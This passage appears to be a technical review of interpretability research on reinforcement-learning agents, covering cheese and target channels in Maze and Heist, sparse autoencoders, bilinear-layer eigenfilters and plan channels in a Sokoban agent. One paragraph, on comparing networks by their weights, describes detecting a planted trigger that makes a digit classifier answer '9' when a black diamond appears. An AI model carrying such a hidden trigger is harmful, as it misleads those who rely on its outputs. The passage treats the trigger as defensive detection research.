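Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, presumably because it also affected cheese-tracking parts of the network that Mini and colleagues had not found. The real cheese was gone during the edits, so those parts carried no evidence of cheese, which would have weakened the false signal. The researchers had tuned the size of each edit for the best result, so a badly chosen size is unlikely to explain the difference.

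Another possible reason is that the edit imitates cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a patch of activations whose strength differs between channels, whereas the edit changes only one activation per channel and uses the same value in every channel. One could distinguish the two explanations by copying the 11 channels from the same maze with the cheese on the target square. The walls would match and the values would be realistic, so any remaining shortfall would have to come from the other 117 channels.

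Mini and colleagues also changed all 128 channels together. They computed the activations at the agent's starting square with and without the cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector as the agent played made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not make the agent much more likely to turn towards the cheese.

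At the starting square, subtracting the vector from the activations with cheese necessarily gives the activations without cheese, because the vector is the difference between the two. The same vector usually kept working after the agent had moved, which is more informative. It also worked in other mazes, as long as their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The layer therefore seems to encode the cheese's position in much the same way regardless of how the walls are arranged.

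However, none of these experiments can show whether channel 55 stands for cheese or for the place to walk to. Cheese is the only target in Maze, so the results would be the same either way. The network also has to represent things that are not targets. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) identified features for walls and open paths in a maze-playing network.

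### Four targets in Heist

Heist has several targets, so it can be used to distinguish cheese-like channels from target channels. In a full level, the agent must collect the blue, green and red keys, in that order, before it can reach the gem. The Cape Town team trained a compact network with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, and it mastered the game. Its five convolutional layers follow the design of the 2020 CoinRun agent, and the later ones have 32 channels each.

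The team built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the foot and one entity at the end of an arm, then recorded a single walk to that entity. At each step, they ran the network on four versions of the frame, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem in the same place. The frames were otherwise identical, so only the entity could cause any difference in the activations. This is a better comparison than four separate episodes, in which the agent might have taken different routes.

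For each channel, the team averaged the activations over the whole grid and plotted that average over time. In the channels that differed most between entities, the curves for the four entities ran roughly parallel at different heights. The correlation between the curves for different entities averaged 0.956 in a late convolutional layer called conv3a and 0.931 in the next one, conv4a. The team concluded that the same channels handle every entity and the level of activation distinguishes a blue key from a gem.

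The correlations don't support this conclusion by themselves, because a correlation ignores constant differences. For example, a channel's average could change as the player moves and always be 2 points higher when the maze contains a blue key. All four curves would then have the same shape, so every correlation would be 1, even though the blue key is the only entity the channel detects. The heights of the curves are better evidence. A channel with four distinct heights distinguishes four entities, while a dedicated channel would have one curve set apart from the other three.

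Averaging over the grid can also hide a detector. If one activation in a 16 × 16 grid rises by 5.5, as in Mini and colleagues' edit to channel 55, the average rises by only 0.02. An experimenter looking for the largest differences in these averages could easily miss a channel that marks one object at one position.

### Redirecting the Heist agent with one number

If the activation level identifies the target, changing that level might change the target. The team tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one entity in each arm, so the agent could walk straight to any of them. They added the same number, or offset, to every activation in one layer and recorded which entity the agent collected first.

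| Layer | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

The agent still navigated the maze with most of these offsets, although it more often collected nothing with the most extreme ones. The gem was the hardest target to steer towards from the later layers. The best result for the gem, 50%, came from an offset in the first layer.

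During an ordinary episode, the average activation of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8, with a jump each time the agent collected something. The strongly negative regions matched the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and each region moved towards zero after the agent collected the entity there. The team calls this spatial gating. In the team's explanation, raising all the activations makes the early game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

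This account does not explain why lowering the activations in conv4a should send the agent to the red key, and the team is unsure why it does. The agent may instead first approach whichever entity has the activation level that the blue key normally has. If the green key's level is lower than the blue key's and the red key's is higher, then raising all the activations would bring the green key to that level, and lowering them would bring the red key to it. The recordings from the T-shaped maze could test this, since they show the order of the levels. But the order cannot be the same throughout the network, because a positive offset in conv2a led the agent to the red key.

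It is also unclear whether the offset uses the mechanism that selects targets in normal play. The offset adds 4.8, which is modest compared with channel 18's rise of 11.8 during an episode. But that rise follows the agent's progress through particular regions, while the offset raises every channel at every position, including walls. The offset could also work even if each entity had its own channels. Later layers give a blue-key channel and a green-key channel different weights, so adding the same number to both may well change which key the agent pursues.

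### Clamping a region to zero

The team's strongest evidence for spatial gating comes from clamping activations, which means holding them at a fixed value. They clamped activations to zero in the regions around three of the four entities. Every path in the maze stayed open, but the agent always went to the fourth entity. When the team shuffled the entities between the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever entities were there. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough for this, and leaving out just one of those 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

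Unlike most of the other interventions, this one uses a value that occurs in normal play. It shows that the activations in a region affect whether the agent goes there, but not that the entities share channels. Clamping every channel in a region removes all evidence of the entity there, so the agent would behave the same way if each entity had its own channel. The 13 channels could similarly be a mixture of several blue-key channels, several green-key channels and so on.

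A more informative version would look for the smallest effective set of channels for each entity separately. If all four sets contained the same channels, the entities would share them. Channels that were needed to hide the blue key but made no difference for the gem would be specialised.

A further problem is that the negative activations may never reach the next layer. If the network replaces negative values with zero directly after conv4a, as many networks do, the next layer receives zero for both −12.6 and −0.8, and clamping an activation to zero has an effect only if it was positive. The agent would then avoid a clamped region because clamping had removed positive evidence of something worth collecting, which is quite different from the team's account. Repeating the measurements on the values that the next layer receives would test this.

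### Does no channel specialise?

The team also trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict which entity the agent should collect next and which direction it should move.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next target | 20% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 88% | 77% | 20% |
| Direction | 25% | 43% | 64% | 52% | 63% | 67% | 21% |

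The layers whose names begin with "fc" are the fully connected ones near the output. The team interprets the table as showing two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. A probe can predict the target from the middle layers with 97% to 99% accuracy. But this accuracy doesn't show whether individual channels specialise, because a probe takes a weighted sum over all the channels. It can do equally well with one dedicated channel per entity or with a pattern spread over 30 channels. The keys still on the board also determine the next target, so a probe only needs to detect those keys.

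Some individual channels in the first layer specialise. The team found five that identify blue keys, five that identify red keys and three that identify the gem, each with more than 90% accuracy. The claim that no channel specialises can therefore apply only to later layers. These early channels may simply detect colours, since the first layer receives the pixels' red, green and blue values directly, and a kernel that responds to blue will find a blue key even if it doesn't respond to the key's shape.

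The first-layer detectors are also hard to reconcile with the 20% accuracy for the whole layer. A probe on the whole layer could copy the best single-channel detectors by giving every other channel a weight of zero, so it should do far better than chance. The score is probably low because the probe failed to learn from a large number of inputs, not because the layer lacks the information. The score for direction at fc3 looks suspicious for the same reason. The network computes its actions at this end, and the agent nearly always finds its way, so the activations there must carry information about where it will move.

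### Looking for features behind the channels

A channel that responds to four entities might be a mixture of four separate signals. A network can represent more things than it has channels by giving each thing its own combination of channels, much as a screen mixes many colours from three. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo such mixing. It turns a list of activations h into a longer list of features z, and then rebuilds h from z:

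z = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

where E and D are tables of weights and b and c are constants. Training minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …)

so that the copy ĥ is accurate while most features are zero at any one time. The number β sets how strongly training favours few active features over an accurate copy. If the Heist network combined separate blue-key and gem signals in its channels, one would hope to find a feature for each.

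The Cape Town team trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a. Each autoencoder had 128 features, four times the layer's 32 channels. When the team ran the agent on the rebuilt activations, it performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the features looked much like the original channels. Setting the same feature to different values could lead the agent to different entities, and no feature belonged to a single entity. The team took this as confirmation that the entities share channels.

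However, an autoencoder can rebuild activations almost perfectly without separating anything. Any channel value a equals max(0, a) − max(0, −a), so two features per channel are enough to copy it exactly. With 32 channels, this takes 64 of the 128 features. Only the penalty on active features discourages such a copy, so a near-perfect reconstruction may mean the penalty was too weak. Training a series of autoencoders with stronger penalties would show whether separate features emerge once copying is heavily penalized.

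To test the features, the team set one channel or feature to a range of values at one position and recorded which entity the agent then pursued. Most of the successful changes needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of those in ordinary episodes. Such experiments show how the later weights respond to extreme input but, as the team notes, they don't show that a feature reaches those values for several entities during a game. For comparison, one could set a feature only to values recorded at real keys and gems.

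Others have had mixed results with sparse autoencoders on networks of this kind. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applied them to a deep Q-network trained on a simple task. Some features were easy to interpret, but many were "dead", meaning they never became active. DuPlessie concludes that the method needs adapting to reinforcement learning. The method has worked better on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when the task is solving mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports features that represent the structure of the maze and agree with a separate analysis of the network's internal connections. Altering these features changed the network's behaviour.

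### An agent that sorts shapes

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues found sparse features for particular kinds of object in a transformer they trained to play the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The study leaves open whether the agent uses these features. The board holds nine coloured shapes, which the agent assigns one at a time to four buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. This experiment used two possible rules, neither of which depended on colour.

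| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules disagree about every shape, so one move shows which rule applies. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts with a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects it. Its weights stay fixed during these games, so the switch depends entirely on the record of earlier moves in its input.

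Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the transformer chooses its moves. For each shape the agent can pick up and each bucket it can choose, they selected every feature that correctly indicated that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time when active. On 10,000 held-out decisions, they measured recall, the share of relevant decisions in which at least one selected feature was active. They also measured the precision of the group, which is how often the agent picked up that shape or chose that bucket when any of the selected features was active.

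| Concept | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (average of 4) | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Bucket (average of 4) | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Recall averaged 0.824 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets when the calculation was repeated with required precisions from 0.30 to 0.98.

The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent chose a bucket only about half the time when one of that bucket's features was active. A group of features can have a lower precision than any of its members. Suppose four features are all active on the same 80 decisions for bucket 2, and each is also active on its own separate set of 20 other decisions. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but the group is active on 80 decisions for bucket 2 and 80 others, so its precision is only 50%. The autoencoder has more than 8,000 features for 256 activations, which makes large, overlapping groups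 easy to find.

Some individual features have a clear meaning. One is active mainly when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeds about half the time. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2. Each combines an object with an action under one of the rules, so neither stands for a circle or a square alone.

All the labels describe the agent's choice. A "triangle" feature is active when the agent picks a triangle, not whenever a triangle is on the board. Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's scores for its possible moves as well as to rebuild the activations, which probably encouraged features that match the agent's choices. They did not change any feature to see whether the move changed, so their results show that separate features carry information about the chosen shape and bucket, but not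 that the agent relies on those features. The Heist study went further in this respect by testing its features through intervention.

### Why Maze and Heist might differ

The number of targets could account for much of the disagreement. Both networks may use channels that mark where to go next. Those channels would look specific to cheese in Maze, where the target is always cheese, and shared between objects in Heist, where the target changes from a blue key to a green one. A simple test would be to replace the cheese in Maze with a key or a gem and see whether channel 55 still responds. A strong response would show that the channel is not specific to cheese, but a failure to respond would be hard to interpret because the network has never encountered a key.

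The networks also differ in size. The Maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 128 channels at the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, compared with 5 layers and 32 channels for Heist. The CoinRun agent had the same compact design as the Heist agent but had nearly separate channels for saws and coins, which counts against the explanation that small networks share channels because they have fewer of them.

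A third possible explanation is that a network shares channels between objects that call for the same behaviour and separates those that do not. The CoinRun agent had to avoid saws and collect coins, so its later layers needed to treat the two differently. A Heist agent walks up to keys and gems in the same way, and only the order matters. Taufeeque and colleagues' results for a Sokoban agent also fit this idea, since they found channels that stand for the direction in which the player or a box will move. But the evidence is thin. The CoinRun team grouped channels by their effect on the value estimate, while the Cape Town team compared average activations, so the difference between their results may come partly from their methods. The Heist results also come mostly from one snapshot of one network. The team found spatial gating in other snapshots from the same training run, but the roles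 of individual channels changed between them.

Researchers could settle the question by applying one method to all these cases. They would train several compact and several large networks on both Maze and Heist, starting from different random weights. For each entity, they would remove it from a frame, record how much each channel changes at the entity's position, and choose the channels that change most. On new levels, they would copy those channels' activations from a frame in which only that entity has moved, and use random channels of similar activation size as a control. If the blue key has dedicated channels, copying them should change the agent's route to the blue key but not its route to the green key. If the two keys share channels, copying the channels chosen for either key should affect both routes.

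Two altered versions of Heist would help to identify the cause. In one, the gem is the only target, as the cheese is in Maze. In the other, touching the red key ends the episode without a reward, so the agent has to avoid it. If the red key gets its own channels only in the version where the agent has to avoid it, networks divide their channels according to what the agent has to do about an object. If all the entities still share channels in that version, while the large networks separate them even in ordinary Heist, network size is the better explanation.

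## How can an object detector be read directly from the weights?

Researchers studying Maze and Heist looked for detectors by running the network on many frames and comparing its activations. A channel that tracked the cheese in all those frames might still respond to something that none of them contained. The weights are the same for every frame, so working out what a channel responds to from the weights alone would give an answer that holds for every possible observation. This is very hard in most networks because they apply a nonlinear function after each weighted sum.

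### Why ordinary layers resist

Suppose a channel computes

a = max(0, 2 × saw − 3 × wall)

where saw and wall are each 1 if the thing is there and 0 if it is not. With a saw and no wall, a is 2, and raising the saw's weight to 2.5 raises a to 2.5. With both, the sum is −1, which the network replaces with zero, and raising the weight to 2.5 changes nothing. The effect of the saw's weight depends on whether there is a wall.

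This replacement of negative sums with zero goes by the name of ReLU. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes what a ReLU layer does to an input x as

m(x) ⊙ Wx

where W holds the layer's weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and m(x) is a list of 1s and 0s that marks which sums were positive. The only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, which is circular if the aim is to explain what the layer does with x. A layer with 32 sums has up to 2³² such lists, about 4.3 billion, and each leaves a different set of weights in effect.

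Sharkey suggested using bilinear layers, an existing design that replaces m(x) with a second set of weighted sums. The layer can still compute more than a weighted sum, even though nothing in it switches on or off.

### Multiplying two weighted sums

Each output of a bilinear layer is the product of two weighted sums of the same input:

g(x) = (w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Every pair of inputs thus has a fixed weight, wᵢvⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the average of wᵢvⱼ and wⱼvᵢ matters. If Q is the matrix of these averages, the output is xᵀQx, which mathematicians call a quadratic form. Q is symmetric, and any symmetric matrix allows the output to be rewritten as

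xᵀQx = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

The f's are the eigenvectors of Q, which are patterns of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the λ's are its eigenvalues. Each term is the square of the input's match with one pattern, multiplied by that pattern's eigenvalue. The formula is exact for every input, and finding the patterns takes no data.

The simplest case is an output of x₁x₂. Its matrix has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. For the input (3, 1), the terms are:

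| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Match with (3, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | +½ | 4/√2 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −½ | 2/√2 | −½ × 2 = −1 |

The contributions add up to 3, which is 3 × 1. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, this output is an AND. For the input (1, 0), the positive term is ¼ and the negative term is −¼. The positive eigenvector therefore responds even when only one input is 1, and the output is correct only because the negative eigenvector cancels that response.

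Any product of two weighted sums behaves like this. Its matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

λ = ½(w · v ± |w||v|)

where |w| is the length of w. A pattern at right angles to both w and v affects neither sum, so its eigenvalue is 0. In the example, w is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), so w · v is 0, both lengths are 1, and the eigenvalues are ±½. A single channel of a bilinear layer therefore never has more than one positive and one negative eigenvalue, whatever the network has learned. To get a richer set, one has to look at a mixture of channels, whose matrix is the corresponding mixture of their matrices. A mixture of 32 channels can have up to 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

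### A trial on handwritten digits

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, on networks with one bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits. A digit's score is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, so each digit has its own matrix, whose eigenvectors can be displayed as pictures. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part.

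They also tested the decomposition on a case with a known answer. They trained a network to label an image "true" if it closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The decomposition yielded one dominant eigenvector, which looked like the target picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring the match gives a pattern and its negative the same score.

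That same property can make an eigenvector hard to interpret, because its light and dark regions may stand for two different things. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to 4s. A negative eigenvector for horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancelled this response. Anyone who looked only at the top eigenvector would have concluded that the network confuses 1s with 4s.

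### A Maze agent with bilinear layers

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extended the method to agents that play from pictures. A bilinear convolutional layer applies two kernels to each patch of its input and multiplies the results. If the kernels cover 3 × 3 positions in 32 channels, the patch is a list of 288 numbers, so each output channel has a 288 × 288 matrix. An eigenvector of that matrix has 288 entries, so it can be arranged as a kernel, which Oozeer and colleagues call an eigenfilter. The channel's output at each position is the sum of the eigenfilters' squared results, each multiplied by its eigenvalue.

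Their agent, Bimpala, is a shortened version of IMPALA, the design with 15 convolutional layers that Mini and colleagues studied, with bilinear layers in place of the ReLU layers. The bilinear convolutions sit in residual blocks, which add each convolution's output to its input. The researchers used PPO to train Bimpala and a ReLU network of the same shape on the easy levels of Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. Bimpala earned about as much reward as the ReLU network, and sometimes more. It generally learned faster, but its value estimates predicted the returns less well.

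### From a probe to a cheese filter

In a network with many layers, researchers must first choose which mixture of channels to decompose. A digit classifier's output layer provides one mixture for each digit, but a Maze agent has no output for "cheese". Oozeer and colleagues got their mixture from a linear probe trained to detect cheese at one square, position (8, 14), using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without cheese.

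Such a probe has a weight for every channel at every position, while the decomposition needs a mixture of channels alone. Singular value decomposition separates the two. It writes the table of probe weights P, with one row per channel and one column per position, as

P = σ₁s₁t₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂t₂ᵀ + …

where each s is a mixture of channels, each t is a map of positions, and σ is the size of the component. For example, if the probe gives one channel the weights (0, 4, 2) at three positions and another channel (0, 2, 1), a single component is enough: the mixture (2, 1) with the map (0, 2, 1). The cheese probe was not that simple. Its first component accounted for 30% of the variance in its weights, and it took 16 components to reach 90%.

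The researchers then decomposed the bilinear layer before the probe, using the first component's mixture of channels as the output. They displayed the top positive and top negative eigenfilters on pairs of mazes with and without the cheese. The positive filter responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other parts of the maze. The negative filter reduced the response to those parts without removing the response to the cheese. Together they formed a cheese detector, much as the two terms of x₁x₂ form an AND.

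This mixture had many nonzero eigenvalues, whereas each individual channel had two, the most a channel can have. Oozeer and colleagues concluded that individual channels are an uninformative way to divide up the layer, but because of that limit, an untrained network would have given the same result. A random mixture of the same channels would be a better control.

### How good is the cheese detector?

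The probe scores cast doubt on how much these filters contribute. Oozeer and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cheese detected. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks scored between 99.88% and 100%, but probes on the outputs of the six bilinear convolutions inside those blocks scored between 0% and 69%. If half the mazes contained cheese, a probe that always answered "cheese" would score 67%.

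A likely explanation is that the probe gets most of its information from the copy of the block's input that bypasses the bilinear layer, while the eigenfilters describe only what the layer adds. Some of the low scores may instead come from probes that failed to learn, since an F1 score of 0% means the probe never found the cheese. The probe's score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a part from the copied input and a part from the bilinear layer. Comparing the two parts over the 4,000 mazes would show how much of the detection the eigenfilters account for.

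The probe also had an easy task. It scored 99.88% on the output of the first convolution, which suggests that the cheese is easy to detect from the pixels. The comparison mazes had no cheese, so a probe that responded to cheese anywhere would have done as well as one that responded only to cheese at (8, 14). Using only one square matters less for the eigenfilters than for the probe, because the network applies the same filters at every position, but another square might have given a different mixture of channels and therefore different filters.

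This detector, too, was found using data as well as the weights. Finding the mixture took 4,000 labelled mazes. The eigenfilters belong to the second bilinear layer, so they are patterns of hidden channels and can't be displayed as pictures of cheese. The researchers therefore had to run the network on mazes to find out what the filters respond to. They report that interpreting the layers without data was very difficult, and that even the frames that most strongly activated an eigenvector tended to be uninformative.

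### Removing eigenfilters

Oozeer and colleagues removed all but the top few eigenfilters of every channel to find out how much of the network the agent needs. They tested each version on the same 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps per maze.

| Layers changed | Eigenfilters kept per channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Solves mazes in more steps |
| Last convolutional layer | 2 | Full performance |
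| All convolutional layers | 0 | Fails |
| All convolutional layers | 1 | Solves mazes with some wrong moves |
| All convolutional layers | 2 | Full performance |

Keeping two eigenfilters per channel gives full recovery because no channel has more than two, so the network is unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this result shows only that the positive and negative filters have to work together. The version with one eigenfilter per channel is more informative, because the agent still reached the cheese even though every channel's output was wrong without the cancelling term.

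The last convolutional layer turned out to be dispensable, though removing it added some steps. The residual block containing that layer still passes on a copy of the block's input, so later layers receive most of the information they use. The 2020 CoinRun agent had no residual connections.

In a separate experiment, the researchers examined the last hidden layer, which is fully connected and bilinear. Each action's score is a mixture of that layer's outputs, so the limit of two does not apply. They found many sizeable eigenvalues, one of them much larger than the rest. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. This is the most surprising of the ablations, because the discarded eigenvectors included some with sizeable eigenvalues. The researchers don't yet know what the kept eigenvectors respond to. They might track the direction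 of the next step or a mixture of several cues.

Twenty mazes are too few to detect moderate damage. An agent that solves all 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Solving a maze within 200 steps is also a lenient standard, because an agent that can't detect where the cheese is may still reach it by wandering.

Oozeer and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the two cheese eigenfilters. They describe their work as showing that the probes are causally relevant, but their ablations kept or removed the top eigenfilters of every channel, whether or not those filters related to cheese. If the two cheese filters matter, removing them should make the agent miss the turn towards the cheese more often than removing two other filters with equally large eigenvalues. The study does show how to derive a candidate detector from the weights, given a direction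 from a probe.

### Decomposing several layers at once

An eigenfilter in the second layer would be easier to interpret if one could trace it back to the pixels. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes doing this by treating each eigenvector of a layer as the output to explain in the layer below, and repeating. But the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. If each output has 300 eigenvectors, two layers give 90,000 and three give 27 million.

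Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* by decomposing a stack of bilinear layers together. Three such layers amount to one polynomial of degree 8, and the method finds which combinations of activations matter to the final output. In a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers, each layer seemed to need between 83 and 229 dimensions when decomposed separately, but between 2 and 13 were enough when the later layers were taken into account. The first two layers were nearly linear, so the researchers could trace the patterns for each digit back to pixels, where the patterns looked like digits.

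Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used the same algebra to compare two networks by their weights alone. In one test, they trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in a corner of the picture. Comparing the network's outputs on ordinary pictures before and after this training did not reveal the change. Their measure detected it without any pictures of the diamond and indicated that it affected the score for 9. This is an advantage over methods that depend on a set of frames. But the measure needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, and it identifies the affected output but not the object responsible.

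Neither method would work on Bimpala as it stands. Between its convolutions, Bimpala keeps only the largest activation in each small region, and taking a maximum is not a polynomial operation. Replacing the maximum with an average would solve the problem, but Oozeer and colleagues have not tested how this would affect the agent's play.

### The price of a special architecture

In the four games, bilinear layers did not reduce the agent's reward, though they have had small drawbacks elsewhere. Pearce and colleagues found that small language models with bilinear layers needed about 6% more data to reach the same performance, but no more computing time. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million parameters. Replacing the standard layers between the attention layers with bilinear ones made almost no difference. Also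 replacing attention, which moves information between words, required about 4% more training data. Riggs estimates that the overall effect is between 15% worse and 10% better.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found a larger gap on pictures of clothing. A bilinear network classified 84.6% correctly, compared with 86.8% for a network that used a common alternative to the bilinear layer. They proposed a modified layer that reached 86.2% and had nearly the same most important eigenvectors as a bilinear layer. However, its output is not an exact quadratic form, so the eigenvectors describe that output only approximately.

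For anyone who wants to explain an existing agent, having to train a new one is a much bigger drawback than the loss of a few percent. The ReLU network that Mini and colleagues studied may detect cheese differently from Bimpala, so Bimpala's filters are not evidence about that network. Even the later Heist study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, to which Oozeer contributed at an early stage, used an ordinary network. Follow-up work on bilinear layers has mostly been on image classifiers and language models.

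One way around this is to convert a trained network's layers to bilinear ones. Pearce and colleagues did this with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making the activation function in its layers linear while continuing to train it. Its prediction error rose slightly. That model already multiplied two weighted sums in each layer, whereas a typical game-playing agent has only one set of kernels per layer and would need a second. One would also have to check that the converted agent still uses the original agent's detectors.

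The architecture can also stay as it is if an approximation is good enough. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a separate network to apply quadratic forms to a trained model's activations. This describes what the model represents but not how its weights compute it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, replaced an ordinary layer with the quadratic function closest to it on average and studied that function's eigenvectors. On a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, the quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. In a game, such an average could hide errors on the objects that matter. An approximation can be excellent overall and still be wrong about every saw if saws appear in 2% of frames.

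## Can an agent's plan be traced to its convolution kernels?

A detector for cheese or saws helps explain decisions that depend on what is in view now. In Sokoban, the right move often depends on a push that comes dozens of steps later, so explaining a single step may require finding a plan inside the network. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced one agent's plans through its weights, from the boxes and targets on the board to the next action.

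### The Sokoban agent

The agent's network, DRC(3,3), follows a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They gave the network no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, to find out whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce planning without them. DRC stands for "deep repeated ConvLSTM", and a ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. The network has three of these layers, each with 32 channels, and makes three passes through all three layers per time step. Each pass is called a tick. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, and activations carry over from one time step to the next.

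The board has 10 × 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The observation has one pixel per square, with a fixed colour for each kind of thing, and each channel has one activation per square. After 2 billion time steps of training on 900,000 generated levels, the agent solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind, 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels and 42.8% of hard ones. When the researchers held the agent still for the first six steps, it solved 81.3% of the medium levels. The board doesn't change during those steps, so the improvement must come from the network's extra computation.

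### What probes had found

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) on 8 × 8 boards. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes on the raw observation. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

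Bush and colleagues then tried to change these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route, and another 200 in which a box did. In each level, they added the probes' weights to the activations to make the agent choose the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random vectors of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

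In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on the network that the 2025 study later analyzed. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The plan read by the probe improved 60% faster during these circles than during other steps at the same stage of an episode. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time for computation.

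More recent evidence also links the plan to the amount of computation. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied Bush and colleagues' method to related agents that run through their layers once per time step. An agent with four layers had a more complete plan at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few steps and played almost as well.

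These probes show that the network represents a plan, but not how the weights produce it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between competing plans. Their later study of the weights found a mechanism that does choose between plans.

### Channels that mark future moves

For the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

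| Group | Channels | What high activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
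| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, and the other groups contain the remaining 37. A box-right channel, for example, is active at a square if the agent plans to push a box from there to the right. The plan is therefore spread over the board, and a longer route needs more active squares but no more channels.

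Two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions. The network handles this by using short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, a long-term channel holds the second push. Once the agent has made the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel.

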